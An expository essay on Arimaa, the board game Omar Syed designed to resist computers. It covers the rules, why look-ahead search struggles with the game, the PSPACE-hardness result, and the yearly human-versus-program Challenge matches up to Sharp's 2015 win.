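# Arimaa and the durability of tests designed to be hard for machines

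## Arimaa, its prize, and what its inventor claimed

Arimaa is a two-player board game that the computer engineer Omar Syed released on 20 November 2002. It uses an ordinary chess set, and Syed designed it to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play well. The game came with a $10,000 prize for the first program to beat strong human players before 2020. People won every yearly match from 2004 to 2014. In April 2015 Sharp, a program by David Wu, won the match and the prize.

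Syed built his test around a machine-hard feature, a property of a task that its designer expects to trouble computers more than people. Other designers of AI tests have since done the same. Arimaa is unusually well documented, with a dated forecast, a public record of twelve matches, and a full description of the winning program published by its author. It can therefore help show whether a test built on a supposed weakness of machines stays informative once people set out to beat it.

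### Deep Blue and the idea for a new game

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, the machine was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Many people saw the rematch as a symbolic test of whether machines were catching up with human intelligence. Deep Blue ran on 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions a second.

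Syed, a former NASA engineer with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, thought the result came from speed and had little to do with intelligence. In his account of the game's origin on the Arimaa website, he wrote that Kasparov had "just been out calculated, not really out smarted". He suspected that the same board and pieces could be used for a different game that required abilities computers lacked. His early attempts were far too complicated. Juhnke (2014), a two-time Arimaa world champion, reports in *Computer-resistant chess variants* that one of them amounted to chess with four moves per turn. Syed dropped the idea, Juhnke writes, because the board would have changed so drastically on every turn that computers would have benefited.

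The idea that worked came on 15 January 1999, while Syed was teaching chess to his four-year-old son Aamir with only the kings and pawns on the board. The pieces should have very simple movements, but a player should be able to move several of them in one turn. The number of possible turns would then grow exponentially, while each small movement stayed easy for a person to picture. (The name is "Aamir" backwards with an extra "a" in front.)

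Syed expected to settle the rules in a weekend, but it took him almost three years, with long breaks. In one late version, a defensive player could stop the opponent from ever winning, so he brought back a rule that lets pieces pull one another and barred pawns from moving backward. The game was then well balanced without the queen and four of the pawns. He added them anyway because he wanted as many possible moves per turn as he could get, and was surprised to find that the game stayed balanced.

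### The rules

Animals replace the chess pieces, so that newcomers can see at a glance which piece is stronger. Each side has sixteen:

| Piece, strongest first | Number per side | Chess piece that stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | King |
| Camel | 1 | Queen |
| Horse | 2 | Rook |
| Dog | 2 | Bishop |
| Cat | 2 | Knight |
| Rabbit | 8 | Pawn |

The players are Gold and Silver. The board has columns a to h and rows 1 to 8, as in chess. Under the official rules on the Arimaa site, the board starts empty. Gold arranges all sixteen gold pieces on rows 1 and 2 in any order, and Silver then does the same on rows 7 and 8. The aim is to get one rabbit to the opposite edge of the board.

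A turn consists of up to four steps. Each step moves a piece to an empty neighbouring square forward, backward, left or right, except that rabbits may not step backward. A player can use all four steps on one piece or divide them among several. Leaving steps unused is legal, but the turn has to change the position.

A piece can push a weaker neighbouring enemy piece into an empty square and take its place, or step away and pull the weaker piece into the square it has just left. Either move takes two steps of the same turn. A piece also freezes any weaker enemy piece next to it. A frozen piece cannot move, although the opponent can still push or pull it, and it can move again as soon as a friendly piece is next to it. Since nothing is stronger than an elephant, no piece can push, pull or freeze one.

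Captures happen only on four trap squares, c3, f3, c6 and f6. A piece on a trap leaves the game at once unless a friendly piece stands next to it. Games usually end when a rabbit reaches its goal. More rarely, a player loses by running out of rabbits or having no legal move. A player may not create the same position a third time, so there are no draws.

Wu (2015), in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, illustrates the notation with a turn that combines these rules: Ef4n Ef5w cf6s Hg4n. Each step gives the piece (a capital letter for gold, lowercase for silver), its starting square and the compass direction it moves, with north towards Silver's side.

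1. The gold elephant steps north from f4 to f5. It now stands next to a silver cat on f6, a trap square where some other silver piece must be keeping the cat safe.
2. The elephant steps west to e5.
3. The cat moves south from f6 to f5, the square the elephant has just left. Steps 2 and 3 together are a pull.
4. A gold horse steps north from g4 to g5.

The cat now stands between the elephant and the horse, with empty squares in front and behind. Both neighbours are stronger and no silver piece is adjacent, so the cat is frozen. Gold also threatens to capture it next turn. If the trap at f3 is empty and no silver piece stands beside it, the elephant can push the cat to f4 and then onto f3 in exactly four steps. Silver can prevent the capture by placing a piece next to f3, where it would protect the cat.

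### How a computer plays such a game

Deep Blue and most other strong chess programs of its time relied on look-ahead search. From the current position, the program tries every legal move on an internal copy of the board, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, and so on to a set depth. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best move for itself on each of its turns and that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. The result, called the minimax value, is the best outcome the program can force against perfect play within the depth it searched.

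Few searches reach the end of the game, so the program has to judge the positions where it stops. It does this with position evaluation, a numerical estimate of which side stands better, made without further look-ahead. A crude evaluation only counts pieces. In the sample turn above, no piece has left the board, so a piece count would show no gain for Gold. A better evaluation would also account for the frozen cat, and its programmer would have to decide how much weight to give it.

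A program that searches *d* turns ahead has about *b* to the power *d* lines of play to examine, where *b* is the branching factor, the average number of different legal moves available on a turn. Chess has a branching factor of about 30, which gives 900 lines after two turns and 810,000 after four. Arimaa's branching factor is more than 17,000, according to the Arimaa site.

Alpha-beta search lets a program skip lines that it has already shown not to matter. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second move. If the first reply it tries wins a horse for the opponent, who gives up nothing in exchange, the second move is already worse than the first, and the program can drop it without examining the other replies. The saving depends on trying that strong reply early, so programs use move ordering, a quick guess at which moves are best, to decide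 which to search first. As Wu explains, good ordering makes alpha-beta search much more efficient. Programmers therefore have several ways to improve a look-ahead program besides buying a faster computer, and Syed's forecast was about what such programs could reach.

### The prize

Syed announced the game and its $10,000 prize together in November 2002, according to Emediawire's *Humans Regain Victory in Man vs. Machine Match* (2004). Arimaa's record of the first match, *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb*, includes the fullest early statement of the terms. Once a year, the best available program would play eight games over the internet against a person chosen by Omar and Aamir Syed. The program had to win the match before 2020. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which also oversaw official chess matches between people and machines, would referee. Nobody could alter the program by hand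 during the match, but it could modify itself automatically, and the human player could study the earlier games between sessions. To collect the money, the winner had to submit a paper describing the program to the ICGA's journal.

The program had to run on a standard computer costing about $1,000. Syed wanted progress in software to decide the outcome, because progress in hardware was "almost guaranteed", according to the terms. The rule excluded purpose-built machines like Deep Blue, but it could not exclude all hardware progress, because the same money bought a faster computer each year.

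The Arimaa Challenge was a benchmark, which in AI research means a fixed task with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It had a simple pass mark that depended on the human baseline, the human performance against which a machine's score is judged. Syed described that baseline in several ways. An early page on the Arimaa site offered the prize money for a program "considerably better" than the top human players. The 2004 terms required a program to beat one chosen player. Later wording on the site required it to beat three selected players, with at least three games against each. After the prize was won, Syed (2015) wrote of beating the top human player.

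A narrow win under the 2004 terms would have been weak evidence that the program was considerably better than anyone, because a program exactly as strong as its opponent would win at least five games out of eight in about 36 per cent of matches by chance.

Differences in strength are easier to discuss on the Elo scale, which chess players devised and which Wu uses for his program. The scale turns a gap in rating points into an expected score, where a win counts one and a draw counts half:

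expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, or odds of roughly 3 to 1, and a lead of 400 points raises it to about 0.91, or 10 to 1. Ratings are meaningful only within the group of players who produced them, so a rating of 2000 in Arimaa cannot be compared with a rating of 2000 in chess.

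Benchmarks stop being useful when they saturate, meaning the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of the problem, defines saturation by two conditions, applied by default to the five best models on a benchmark. Their scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are alike but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. A pass mark set by human players, like the one for the Arimaa prize, differs from a ceiling. Once a program has beaten the best people, the prize has served its purpose, but games between programs can still show that one is better.

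### Levy's bet

Syed named a 1968 bet by the chess master David Levy as a precedent for his prize. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, tell the story in Levy's voice. Levy, then the Scottish champion, had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in artificial intelligence, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of the wager. Syed gives the sum as $3,000, probably because other researchers later joined in and raised the total to £1,250.

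The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts that for most of the decade no program was good enough to be worth a formal match, and that Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe computer. In 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, which its developers later turned into Deep Blue.

Syed admired the bet for the interest it had stirred up in computer chess. His own challenge copied the deadline and the money, but unlike Levy, who had bet on an existing game, Syed could choose rules that he expected to favour people. He also cared how a program would win, which Levy's bet did not cover.

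### Two claims

Syed made one claim about dates and another, broader one about what a victory would mean. On the early Arimaa page, he estimated that a system that "uses only the look ahead approach" would not defeat the best human player until at least 2020, even if hardware kept improving at the rate of the time. He added that advances in artificial intelligence that brought programs closer to the way people play could "reduce this time significantly". A computer victory before 2020 would therefore prove him wrong only if the winner used look-ahead alone.

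Much then depends on the word "only". Every practical look-ahead program evaluates positions using a good deal of knowledge about the game that people have built into it. On a strict reading, hardly any program has ever used only look-ahead, Deep Blue included, and the forecast would be nearly impossible to refute. But Syed gave Deep Blue as his example of the standard look-ahead approach, and he knew that chess programs also used stored openings and endgames. The fairer reading is that he meant programs like Deep Blue, with a deep search and a hand-built evaluation, in which case the forecast can fail.

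More broadly, Syed hoped the challenge would bring forth "some new and radically different approaches" to game playing that would be useful in many other fields. The 2004 terms list pattern recognition, machine learning, neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and expert systems as areas that might contribute. Syed wrote that once computers could defeat even the best players, "we can then rightfully wonder if they now have real intelligence". These statements are cautious, but his account of the game's origin goes further. In it, he says he set out to make a game that would *require* the kind of intelligence people have. This is a claim of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Syed never defined that ability. He came closest after winning the 2004 match himself, when he told Emediawire that computers were still far behind at long-term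 strategic decisions, especially when there were many creative options.

The prize terms did not enforce the broad claim. A developer could enter a program of any design, including a plain look-ahead program with a better evaluation, and collect the money if it won. Syed relied on the rules of Arimaa to make the game too hard for such programs, so that any winner would have to be something new.

The broad claim therefore depends on the narrow one. Syed denied that Deep Blue's victory showed intelligence, because the machine had won by calculating. He thought an Arimaa victory would be different because he believed calculation could not win at Arimaa, at least not soon. If a program had won early by learning to play as people do, the forecast would have held and the broad claim would have gained support. But if a program like Deep Blue could win on a $1,000 computer before 2020, the forecast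 would be wrong, and by Syed's own standard the victory would be no better evidence of real intelligence than Kasparov's defeat.

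## The argument from the rules: why Arimaa should favour people

Before anyone had written a strong Arimaa program, Syed published his reasons for expecting people to win. On an early page of the Arimaa site, he argued that the number of possible moves would stop a program from searching far ahead. He added that programs could not rely on stored openings and endings as they did in chess, because players choose their own starting positions and games often finish with most of the pieces still on the board. He also described Arimaa as more positional than chess, with fewer of the short tactical combinations that computers are good at finding.

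### Counting the moves and set-ups

The usual figure of 17,000 moves a turn comes from *A Look at the Arimaa Branching Factor* (Haskin, 2006). Haskin took 23,022 games played on the Arimaa site up to the end of 2005 and had a program generate every legal move in every position. Giving each game equal weight, he found an average of 17,281 moves a turn and a median of 14,889. Players have about 3,200 moves on their first turn after setting up, and the average peaks at about 21,500 a few turns later. One position allowed 219,909 moves. For chess, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35.

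These counts treat two moves as the same if they lead to the same position. For example, stepping with the elephant and then a rabbit usually gives the same result as stepping with the rabbit first. Fotland (2006), in *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program*, estimates that a typical position allows about 300,000 four-step sequences but only 20,000 to 30,000 distinct moves. Fotland wrote Bomb, the program that lost to Syed in the first match.

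Under Arimaa's rules, a player can place eight rabbits on sixteen squares in 12,870 ways and arrange the other eight pieces on the remaining squares in 5,040 ways. That makes 64,864,800 set-ups for each side, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ starting positions for the two sides together.

*Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa*, Wu's undergraduate thesis (2011), compares the game with chess and Go. His figure for moves per turn is a little below Haskin's because Wu used a different sample, 14,115 games between fairly strong players.

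| | Chess | Go | Arimaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average moves available per turn | 35 | 250 | 16,064 |
| Average length of a game, in turns | 80 | 150 | 92 |
| Possible positions | 10⁴⁷ | 10¹⁷² | 10⁴³ |
| Lines of play in a game of average length | 10¹²³ | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁰² |

Arimaa has fewer possible positions than chess, partly because rabbits can't be promoted to stronger pieces as pawns can. Wu found this surprising, since world-class programs already existed for most popular games with so few positions. If size makes Arimaa hard for computers, it must be because of the number of sequences of moves a program has to search.

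### Syed's calculation

Syed assumed 20,000 moves a turn and asked how long a computer would need to look ahead two turns for each player. Those four turns give 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, positions. At a billion positions a second, five times the speed of Deep Blue, the search would take 160 million seconds, or about five years. With Haskin's average, it would take just under three years.

The sum is correct for a program that examines every line. Syed acknowledged that real programs skip many of them, and he wrote that the remainder would still be too large for a deep search, but he gave no figure for it. A mathematical result from 1975 supplies one. In *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975), Knuth and Moore proved how few final positions alpha-beta search can get away with if it always tries the best move first. For *W* moves a turn and a search *D* turns deep, the minimum, as Marsland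 states it, is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down to a whole number.

The reasoning behind the formula is easiest to follow for four turns. Suppose the program's best move leads to a level game. To prove this, the program must establish two facts.

1. The move guarantees at least a level game. The program needs only one good move on each of its own turns, but it has to consider every reply by the opponent. That takes 1 × 20,000 × 1 × 20,000 positions.
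2. No other move guarantees more. The program now has to consider all its own moves, but one good reply to each is enough to rule it out. That takes 20,000 × 1 × 20,000 × 1 positions.

One line of play belongs to both counts, so the total is 2 × 20,000² − 1, or about 8 × 10⁸. Syed's imaginary computer would finish in 0.8 seconds.

No program can order moves perfectly, because it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta search saves nothing, and the search takes the full five years. Ordinary ordering mistakes add much less time. By a rough calculation, a program that typically had to try a hundred replies before finding one that refuted a bad move would do about a hundred times the minimum work, which would take the imaginary computer 80 seconds.

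Chess programs came close to the ideal. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) collected published measurements for four of them, which had searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. It also reported tests of strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Where one of these programs could stop early, the first move it tried was usually the one that allowed it to stop. This happened more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time in positions it had searched deeply. In positions near the end of the search, the figure was about 90 per cent in chess and checkers and 75 per cent in Othello. Good ordering mattered most in searches an even number of turns deep, like Syed's. An Arimaa program that ordered moves as well as those chess programs could complete his five-year search in about two seconds on the same imaginary computer.

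Contestants for the prize had to use something much slower. On a 2.4 GHz Pentium, according to Fotland, Bomb examined 200,000 to 250,000 positions a second. At that speed, searching every line four turns deep would take more than 20,000 years. Perfect ordering would bring this down to about an hour, but Bomb had about three minutes a move. (Bomb also counted the positions between steps, so the comparison is approximate.)

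Fotland thought a program had to search at least five turns ahead to compete with strong players, because attacks develop slowly. A fifth turn raises the minimum to about 8 × 10¹² positions, which would take Bomb's computer more than a year. Better ordering alone could not reduce the search enough, so a program would also have to discard moves without proving that they were bad, which Marsland called "error prone and dangerous" in chess.

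In practice, Bomb completed searches 10 or 11 steps deep, a little under three turns, and followed some lines further. Seven years later, Wu put the limit for a search of all moves at about three turns. Syed's conclusion about brute-force search on an ordinary computer therefore held up well, although his five-year figure does little to explain why.

### Few captures, and the missing databases

Chess programs can guess good moves simply by trying captures first, starting with the most valuable piece they can take. This works because a capture often refutes a bad move.

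Captures are harder to arrange in Arimaa. The defender can often save a threatened piece by moving it away or bringing up another piece, and an elephant next to a trap keeps every friendly piece there safe, since nothing can dislodge the elephant. Wu explains that a player usually has to make several threats at once, which requires a positional advantage built up over many turns. In his 2015 paper, he adds that a bad attack often fails because the opponent can defend the piece in four steps or make a counterthreat. A program looking for such a reply has thousands of quiet moves to consider.

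The shortage of captures also makes positions harder to evaluate. If neither side can win a piece within the three turns a program can search, the piece count is the same at the end of almost every line. The program then has to choose by subtler features such as trap control and frozen pieces. Pieces of equal strength cannot push each other, so they may stay deadlocked for a long time. Fotland points out that players also give up pieces to threaten a goal much more often than chess players sacrifice pieces for an attack, and a program that relies mainly on material will misjudge these positions.

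Wu made progress on the ordering problem. When a move had refuted one line, trying it early in similar lines made the search tens or hundreds of times faster, and deep searches gained even more. His program Sharp later ranked moves by patterns learned from experts' games.

Syed's arguments about databases are weaker. Free set-up makes it impractical to store openings as chess programs do, but Juhnke argues that stored openings had little to do with computers' advantage in chess. Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, removed those openings and hardly changed the balance between people and programs. Fotland also reports that Arimaa players soon settled on several popular arrangements, so a program would meet less variety than the 64 million possible set-ups allow.

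Programs also didn't need an endgame database to play endings well. Wu wrote in 2011 that they frequently outplayed the best people after many exchanges, when the board had opened up and both sides were threatening to reach the goal. Ordinary search worked well when few pieces were left, so the lack of a database helped people very little, although Syed was right that one would be useless in a game that ended with nearly all the pieces on the board.

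### Hard for computers, or hard for everyone?

A game that is very hard for computers gives them no disadvantage against people if people find it just as hard. A later page on the Arimaa site dismisses this worry, asserting that the number of moves "does not seem to affect humans". Wu thinks it affects people strongly, but that they compensate by recognising good patterns and splitting the position into smaller problems. He writes that the best players can play consistently well while considering as few as two or three moves a turn.

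Syed's abandoned four-move chess shows that the number of possible moves does not by itself determine whether a game favours people. Four chess moves in a row, with about 35 choices each time, would give around 1.5 million sequences a turn, five times Fotland's estimate for Arimaa. But a queen that could move four times in a row might cross the board and take several pieces before the opponent could respond. Syed dropped the idea because a person could spend ten minutes studying one side of the board and find it unrecognisable a turn later.

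Arimaa keeps the large choice of moves but limits how much each one can change the board. Wu describes the board as changing slowly "per amount of branching". The four steps in a turn can move one piece at most four squares, or several pieces a square or two each. A dog in one corner cannot affect the trap in the opposite corner next turn, so a player can often judge the two areas separately, and the judgement may still hold a few turns later. This lets people plan ahead and picture good moves without listing the alternatives.

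This argument is better than the one from the branching factor, but harder to test from the rules. Syed could calculate the size of a search, but nobody can calculate how much a slowly changing board helps a person. A program can also exploit that regularity if its programmer finds a way to represent the patterns. Wu argues that the rules suit the way people already think, which leaves open how long it would take to give a program something equivalent.

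### Juhnke's criteria

In February 2014, after people had won the yearly Challenge ten times in a row, Juhnke published seven pieces of advice for inventors of computer-resistant games. He was responding to several proposed chess variants and wanted a way to judge such games before anyone had written strong programs for them. The last column shows how his advice applies to Arimaa.

| Juhnke's advice | His reason | Arimaa |
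|---|---|---|
| Do not worry about opening books | Removing them in Chess960 made little difference | Free set-up counts for little |
| Be wary of added complexity | It burdens people too, as in Seirawan Chess, which adds two powerful pieces | The 17,000 moves are not an advantage in themselves |
| Leave out moves that people struggle to picture | Exact calculation wins in chaotic positions | Every piece moves one square at a time |
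| Rely on people's sense of space | People are good at reading groups of pieces that stay together | Freezing and trap defence depend on neighbouring squares |
| Add possible moves without sudden changes | Computers cope better with upheaval, as in Octi, a game built to have many moves | Four steps change only a small part of the board |
| Keep small signs of progress available | A slow game can otherwise reach a standstill | Players can gain ground by pulling or freezing pieces |
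| Give the game strategic depth | People need better ideas to discover | Only experience could show this |

Juhnke admitted that his last item was "cheating", since nobody can prove strategic depth in advance. He suggested some signs to look for in early play. A good player might be able to remember the position without seeing the board, or beat several beginners at once while spending only seconds on each move. Evenly matched players might win in different ways, and their ideas about what to aim for might still be changing. These signs can be checked only after people have played the game, so they go beyond an argument from the rules.

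Arimaa's close fit with the list is weak evidence that the list can predict which games will resist computers, because Juhnke already knew that Arimaa had resisted them when he chose the criteria. A former Arimaa champion, he used the game's history as evidence for his seventh item.

He was more sceptical about such games in general. In his experience, people call a chess variant computer-resistant only until "someone takes the trouble to write a dominant program for it", so an unbeaten game may be one that no good programmer has worked on. Juhnke thought Arimaa had been properly tested, because its challengers included people who had written champion programs for chess, Go, Octi and rock-paper-scissors. He wrote, fourteen months before Sharp won the prize, that the game had survived so much scrutiny that it no longer needed arguments from plausibility.

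### A game with no experts

Fotland had raised another objection in January 2003, when Syed invited him to write a program. He agreed that Arimaa was harder for computers than chess, though much easier than Go. But he thought he could win the prize, partly because, as he later wrote, "Arimaa is a new game, and people are not very good at it yet."

He began work in February, and by May Bomb was the highest-rated player on the Arimaa site. When he looked again in September, several people had overtaken it because they had found new strategies and stopped blundering away pieces. Juhnke similarly says that Bomb did well early on because everyone was playing blindly and the program, which checked every possibility, made fewer mistakes.

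The rules and the branching factor were the same in May as in September, but the level of human play had changed. Anyone arguing from the rules has to assume some level of human skill, and for a new game nobody knows how high that level will rise or how quickly. Syed's case therefore depended on the game having hidden strategic depth that people could learn faster than programmers could code it. He was right for a decade, but he could not have known this from the number of moves.

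### The proof that Arimaa is PSPACE-hard

Mathematicians have a stricter notion of difficulty, which Rin and Schipper (2024) applied to the game in *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard*, nine years after Sharp's victory. They asked how hard it is to decide whether a given player can force a win from a given position. To answer this, they had to extend Arimaa to boards of any size, *n* squares by *n*, which they did by laying copies of the normal board and its traps side by side.

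PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in the class. On the standard assumption that no fast method exists for the whole class, no program can solve every position on ever larger Arimaa boards in a reasonable time.

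The proof starts from a simpler game already known to be this hard, in which two players take turns marking connected points in a network. Rin and Schipper showed how to translate any such network into a huge Arimaa position, where strong pieces form walls and a cat passing through a specially built structure represents the marking of a point. Gold can force a win in the Arimaa position exactly when the corresponding player can win the marking game, so anyone who could solve Arimaa positions quickly could also solve the marking game quickly. James Storer had used the same strategy for chess in 1983, but chess has pieces that can cross the board in a single move. Rin and Schipper had to make it work with pieces that move only one square at a time.

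The theorem describes how the work of settling a position grows with the size of the board, so it has no bearing on whether people or programs play better on the normal board, whose size is fixed. On 64 squares, a computer could in principle settle every position in a fixed amount of time, though Rin and Schipper note that this time would be impractically long. The theorem also concerns perfect play in the hardest positions, including artificial ones with far more elephants than a real game allows. To beat a person, a program only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes in the positions that arise in play.

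Chess, checkers and Go are all at least PSPACE-hard when extended to larger boards, yet computers outplay people at all three on ordinary boards. Researchers have even found a perfect strategy for ordinary checkers from the starting position. The theorem applies to people as well, since they have no fast method for solving positions on the larger boards either.

### Difficulty for a particular method

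When the game first appeared in the ICGA's journal, Syed and Syed (2003) described it as designed to be difficult for computers "using a brute force tree search approach". The Arimaa site often shortened this to "difficult for computers", which is a much broader claim. The calculations support the original wording, because they show that a program on an ordinary computer could not examine all the moves far enough ahead to detect a slow attack.

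The rules alone don't show how much of that search a program could do without. Fotland had written about 700 lines of code for Bomb that estimated, from the position alone, how many steps each rabbit needed to reach the goal. He tested it on 50 positions from real games in which one side could force a goal in 10 to 12 steps. With the new code, Bomb solved all 50, in an average of 1.2 seconds. Without it, and with ten minutes for each position, Bomb solved 21. The branching factor and the computer were the same in both tests. A programmer's knowledge of one feature of the game had replaced several steps of search, and nobody could tell from the rules how many more such features programmers would find.

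## The match record from 2004 to 2015

The twelve Arimaa Challenge matches give a rough yearly measure of the gap between the best programs and strong human players. The scores below come from the Arimaa site. The defenders were the people chosen to face the program, and their ranks are based only on games between people. Where a year has four ranks, a substitute played some of the games.

In 13 games, the defender gave up a piece as a handicap. The last column leaves those games out.

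| Year | Program | Ranks of the defenders | Score (people–program) | Program's wins in games without a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bomb | 1 | 8–0 | 0 of 7 |
| 2005 | Bomb | 5 | 7–1 | 1 of 8 |
| 2006 | Bomb | 1, 2, 5 | 8–1 | 0 of 8 |
| 2007 | Bomb | 1, 9, 12, 23 | 8–1 | 1 of 5 |
| 2008 | Bomb | 2, 3, 20, 24 | 9–0 | 0 of 9 |
| 2009 | Clueless | 1, 2, 14, 18 | 7–2 | 1 of 7 |
| 2010 | Marwin | 3, 10, 23 | 6–3 | 2 of 8 |
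| 2011 | Marwin | 3, 7, 14 | 8–1 | 0 of 8 |
| 2012 | Briareus | 1, 2, 5 | 6–3 | 3 of 8 |
| 2013 | Marwin | 4, 6, 31 | 8–1 | 1 of 7 |
| 2014 | Ziltoid | 3, 12, 73 | 7–2 | 2 of 9 |
| 2015 | Sharp | 1, 4, 13 | 2–7 | 7 of 9 |

(The defender ranked 73rd in 2014 specialised in playing against programs and had met too few people for an accurate rank.)

Before 2015, people won 82 of the 97 games, including nine of the 13 handicap games. Programs therefore won 11 games on level terms in eleven years. Defenders ranked in the top four won all 37 of their level games in that period, but in 2015 the program Sharp won four of its six games against players of that rank.

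### People overtake Bomb

People overtook Bomb between May and September 2003. Fotland left the May version running on the site, which provides a fixed baseline for estimating how fast people improved. In May, no person had been rated above Bomb. When Fotland wrote his paper on the program, the current Bomb was rated about 225 points above the May version, and the best human player was another 125 points ahead. The top human rating had therefore risen by at least 350 points relative to the May version in about a year. A player with a 350-point lead should win roughly seven games out of eight.

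With a rating gap of 125 points, Bomb should have won about one game in three. In the first Challenge match, in February 2004, it lost all eight games to Syed, even though he gave up a rabbit in the last one. A program with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would lose eight in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. The rating may have been off, but Syed could also study one opponent and aim at its weaknesses, an advantage that ratings don't capture.

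Fotland knew some of those weaknesses. Bomb misjudged pieces that were stuck on traps or tied down defending them, and it lost many games as a result. It was good at stopping rabbits, so strong players switched to immobilising its pieces and winning material, and tried for the goal only once they were far ahead. This took time, and the games in ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* lasted between 38 and 96 moves, compared with the 30 to 40 that Fotland gives as typical for Arimaa. He thought none of Syed's wins had been easy. After the match, players discovered that they could sacrifice a piece to shut in an enemy elephant permanently, which made Bomb easier to beat.

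Frank Heinemann, who had won the first human world championship, defended against Bomb in 2005 and won 7–1. Bomb's win in the fourth game was the first by a program in the Challenge. According to ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship and Challenge 2005*, Bomb and Jeff Bacher's program Clueless had each scored five points out of six in the selection tournament and beaten each other once. Bomb qualified because its wins took 32 moves on average, compared with almost 44 for Clueless.

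### An abandoned program as a yardstick

Fotland stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, but his program Bomb kept winning the yearly computer championship until 2008. Fotland (2015) counts five computer titles and five match losses to human players. Nobody improved the program for the last three of those matches, so any change in the results came from the human players or from faster hardware.

The scores hardly changed, from 7–1 in 2005 to 9–0 in 2008, because people were already winning nearly every game and had little room to do better. The handicap games are more informative. In 2006 Paul Mertens, ranked fifth, gave up a camel against Bomb in his last game and lost. A year later Karl Juhnke, ranked first, gave up a dog in his first game, a horse in his second and a camel in his third, and won all three.

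In Bomb's evaluation, a dog was worth three rabbits, a horse six and a camel 11. Wu compares a rabbit to a pawn in chess, where players commonly count a queen as nine pawns. By that measure, when Juhnke won his last game without a camel, it was like beating a chess program after giving it a queen. The comparison somewhat overstates his achievement, since lost pieces matter less in Arimaa than in chess, and it rests on a single game. Still, an extra camel would have been a large advantage against an opponent of similar strength.

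The rankings also suggest that there were more strong human players than before. Syed was ranked first when he beat Bomb in 2004. By 2008 he was ranked 24th, but he still won both his games against Bomb as a substitute that year.

People had also had years to practise against Bomb, and some of what they learned may have worked only against it. In 2009 several new programs overtook Bomb, and the strongest, Clueless, won two games in the Challenge. Juhnke had given up a dog in one of them. Clueless was stronger than Bomb and less familiar, and nine games are too few to tell which mattered more.

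### Six years without a trend

From 2009 to 2014, three developers besides Bacher competed seriously for the computer title: Mattias Hultgren with Marwin, Ricardo Barreira with Briareus and Ziltoid, and Wu with Sharp. In 2010 Marwin became the first program to win two games out of three against a single defender. In 2012 Briareus beat the fifth-ranked player, Eric Momsen, three times in a row.

The programs' yearly totals were two, three, one, three, one and two wins, an average of two in nine games. A program with exactly that chance of winning each game would usually finish within one or two wins of the average, so luck alone could account for the variation. The 6–3 score in 2010 and the 8–1 score in 2011 are therefore not good evidence that the gap between humans and programs narrowed and then widened again.

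Human players and programs both improved during this period. The Challenge results showed no progress by the programs because a match score records only the difference between the two sides. Wu, who also watched programs play each other, describes the programs of this period as "ever-improving" and writes that their steady improvement after 2009 had made a chess-style program "a good bet" to succeed eventually.

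Chance cannot plausibly explain the 2015 result. A program that won two games in nine on average would win seven or more out of nine about once in 1,600 matches.

### How the rules changed

The original eight-game match against one person set a low bar. Under the tiebreak in *2004 Arimaa Challenge*, a 4–4 result went to the side whose wins had taken fewer moves on average, so a program exactly as strong as its opponent had an even chance of winning the prize. It could try again the next year, which raised its chance of winning at least once to 75 per cent.

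After the 2005 match, Syed brought in three defenders to take some of the psychological pressure off individual volunteers. The program now had to win at least two games out of three against each defender. A program exactly as strong as each defender had a one in eight chance of beating all three.

The change also made the test less dependent on one person, which was important because Arimaa had so few strong players. When Fotland wrote his paper, only four people had higher ratings than Bomb. With a single defender, the organisers could easily have picked someone much weaker than the best player, or the best player could have played badly that fortnight. In 2012, Briareus won all its games against Momsen, the fifth-ranked player, and lost all six to the top two. The sole defender in 2005 had also been ranked fifth. If Syed had kept the old format and picked Momsen in 2012, a program might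 have won the prize three years earlier than it did.

With three defenders, the difficulty of the challenge still varied with their ranks, even when the wording of the rules stayed the same. The defenders ranked first, second and fifth in 2012, and fourth, sixth and 31st in 2013. The program had to beat all three, so the strongest mattered most, and at least one defender ranked in the top four every year from 2006 on.

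Syed also changed how the challenger was chosen. In 2006, according to *The 2006 Arimaa Computer World Championship*, the winner of the computer championship went straight to the match. From 2007, the top two programs first had to play public games against people in a stage called the screening, and the program that did better met the defenders.

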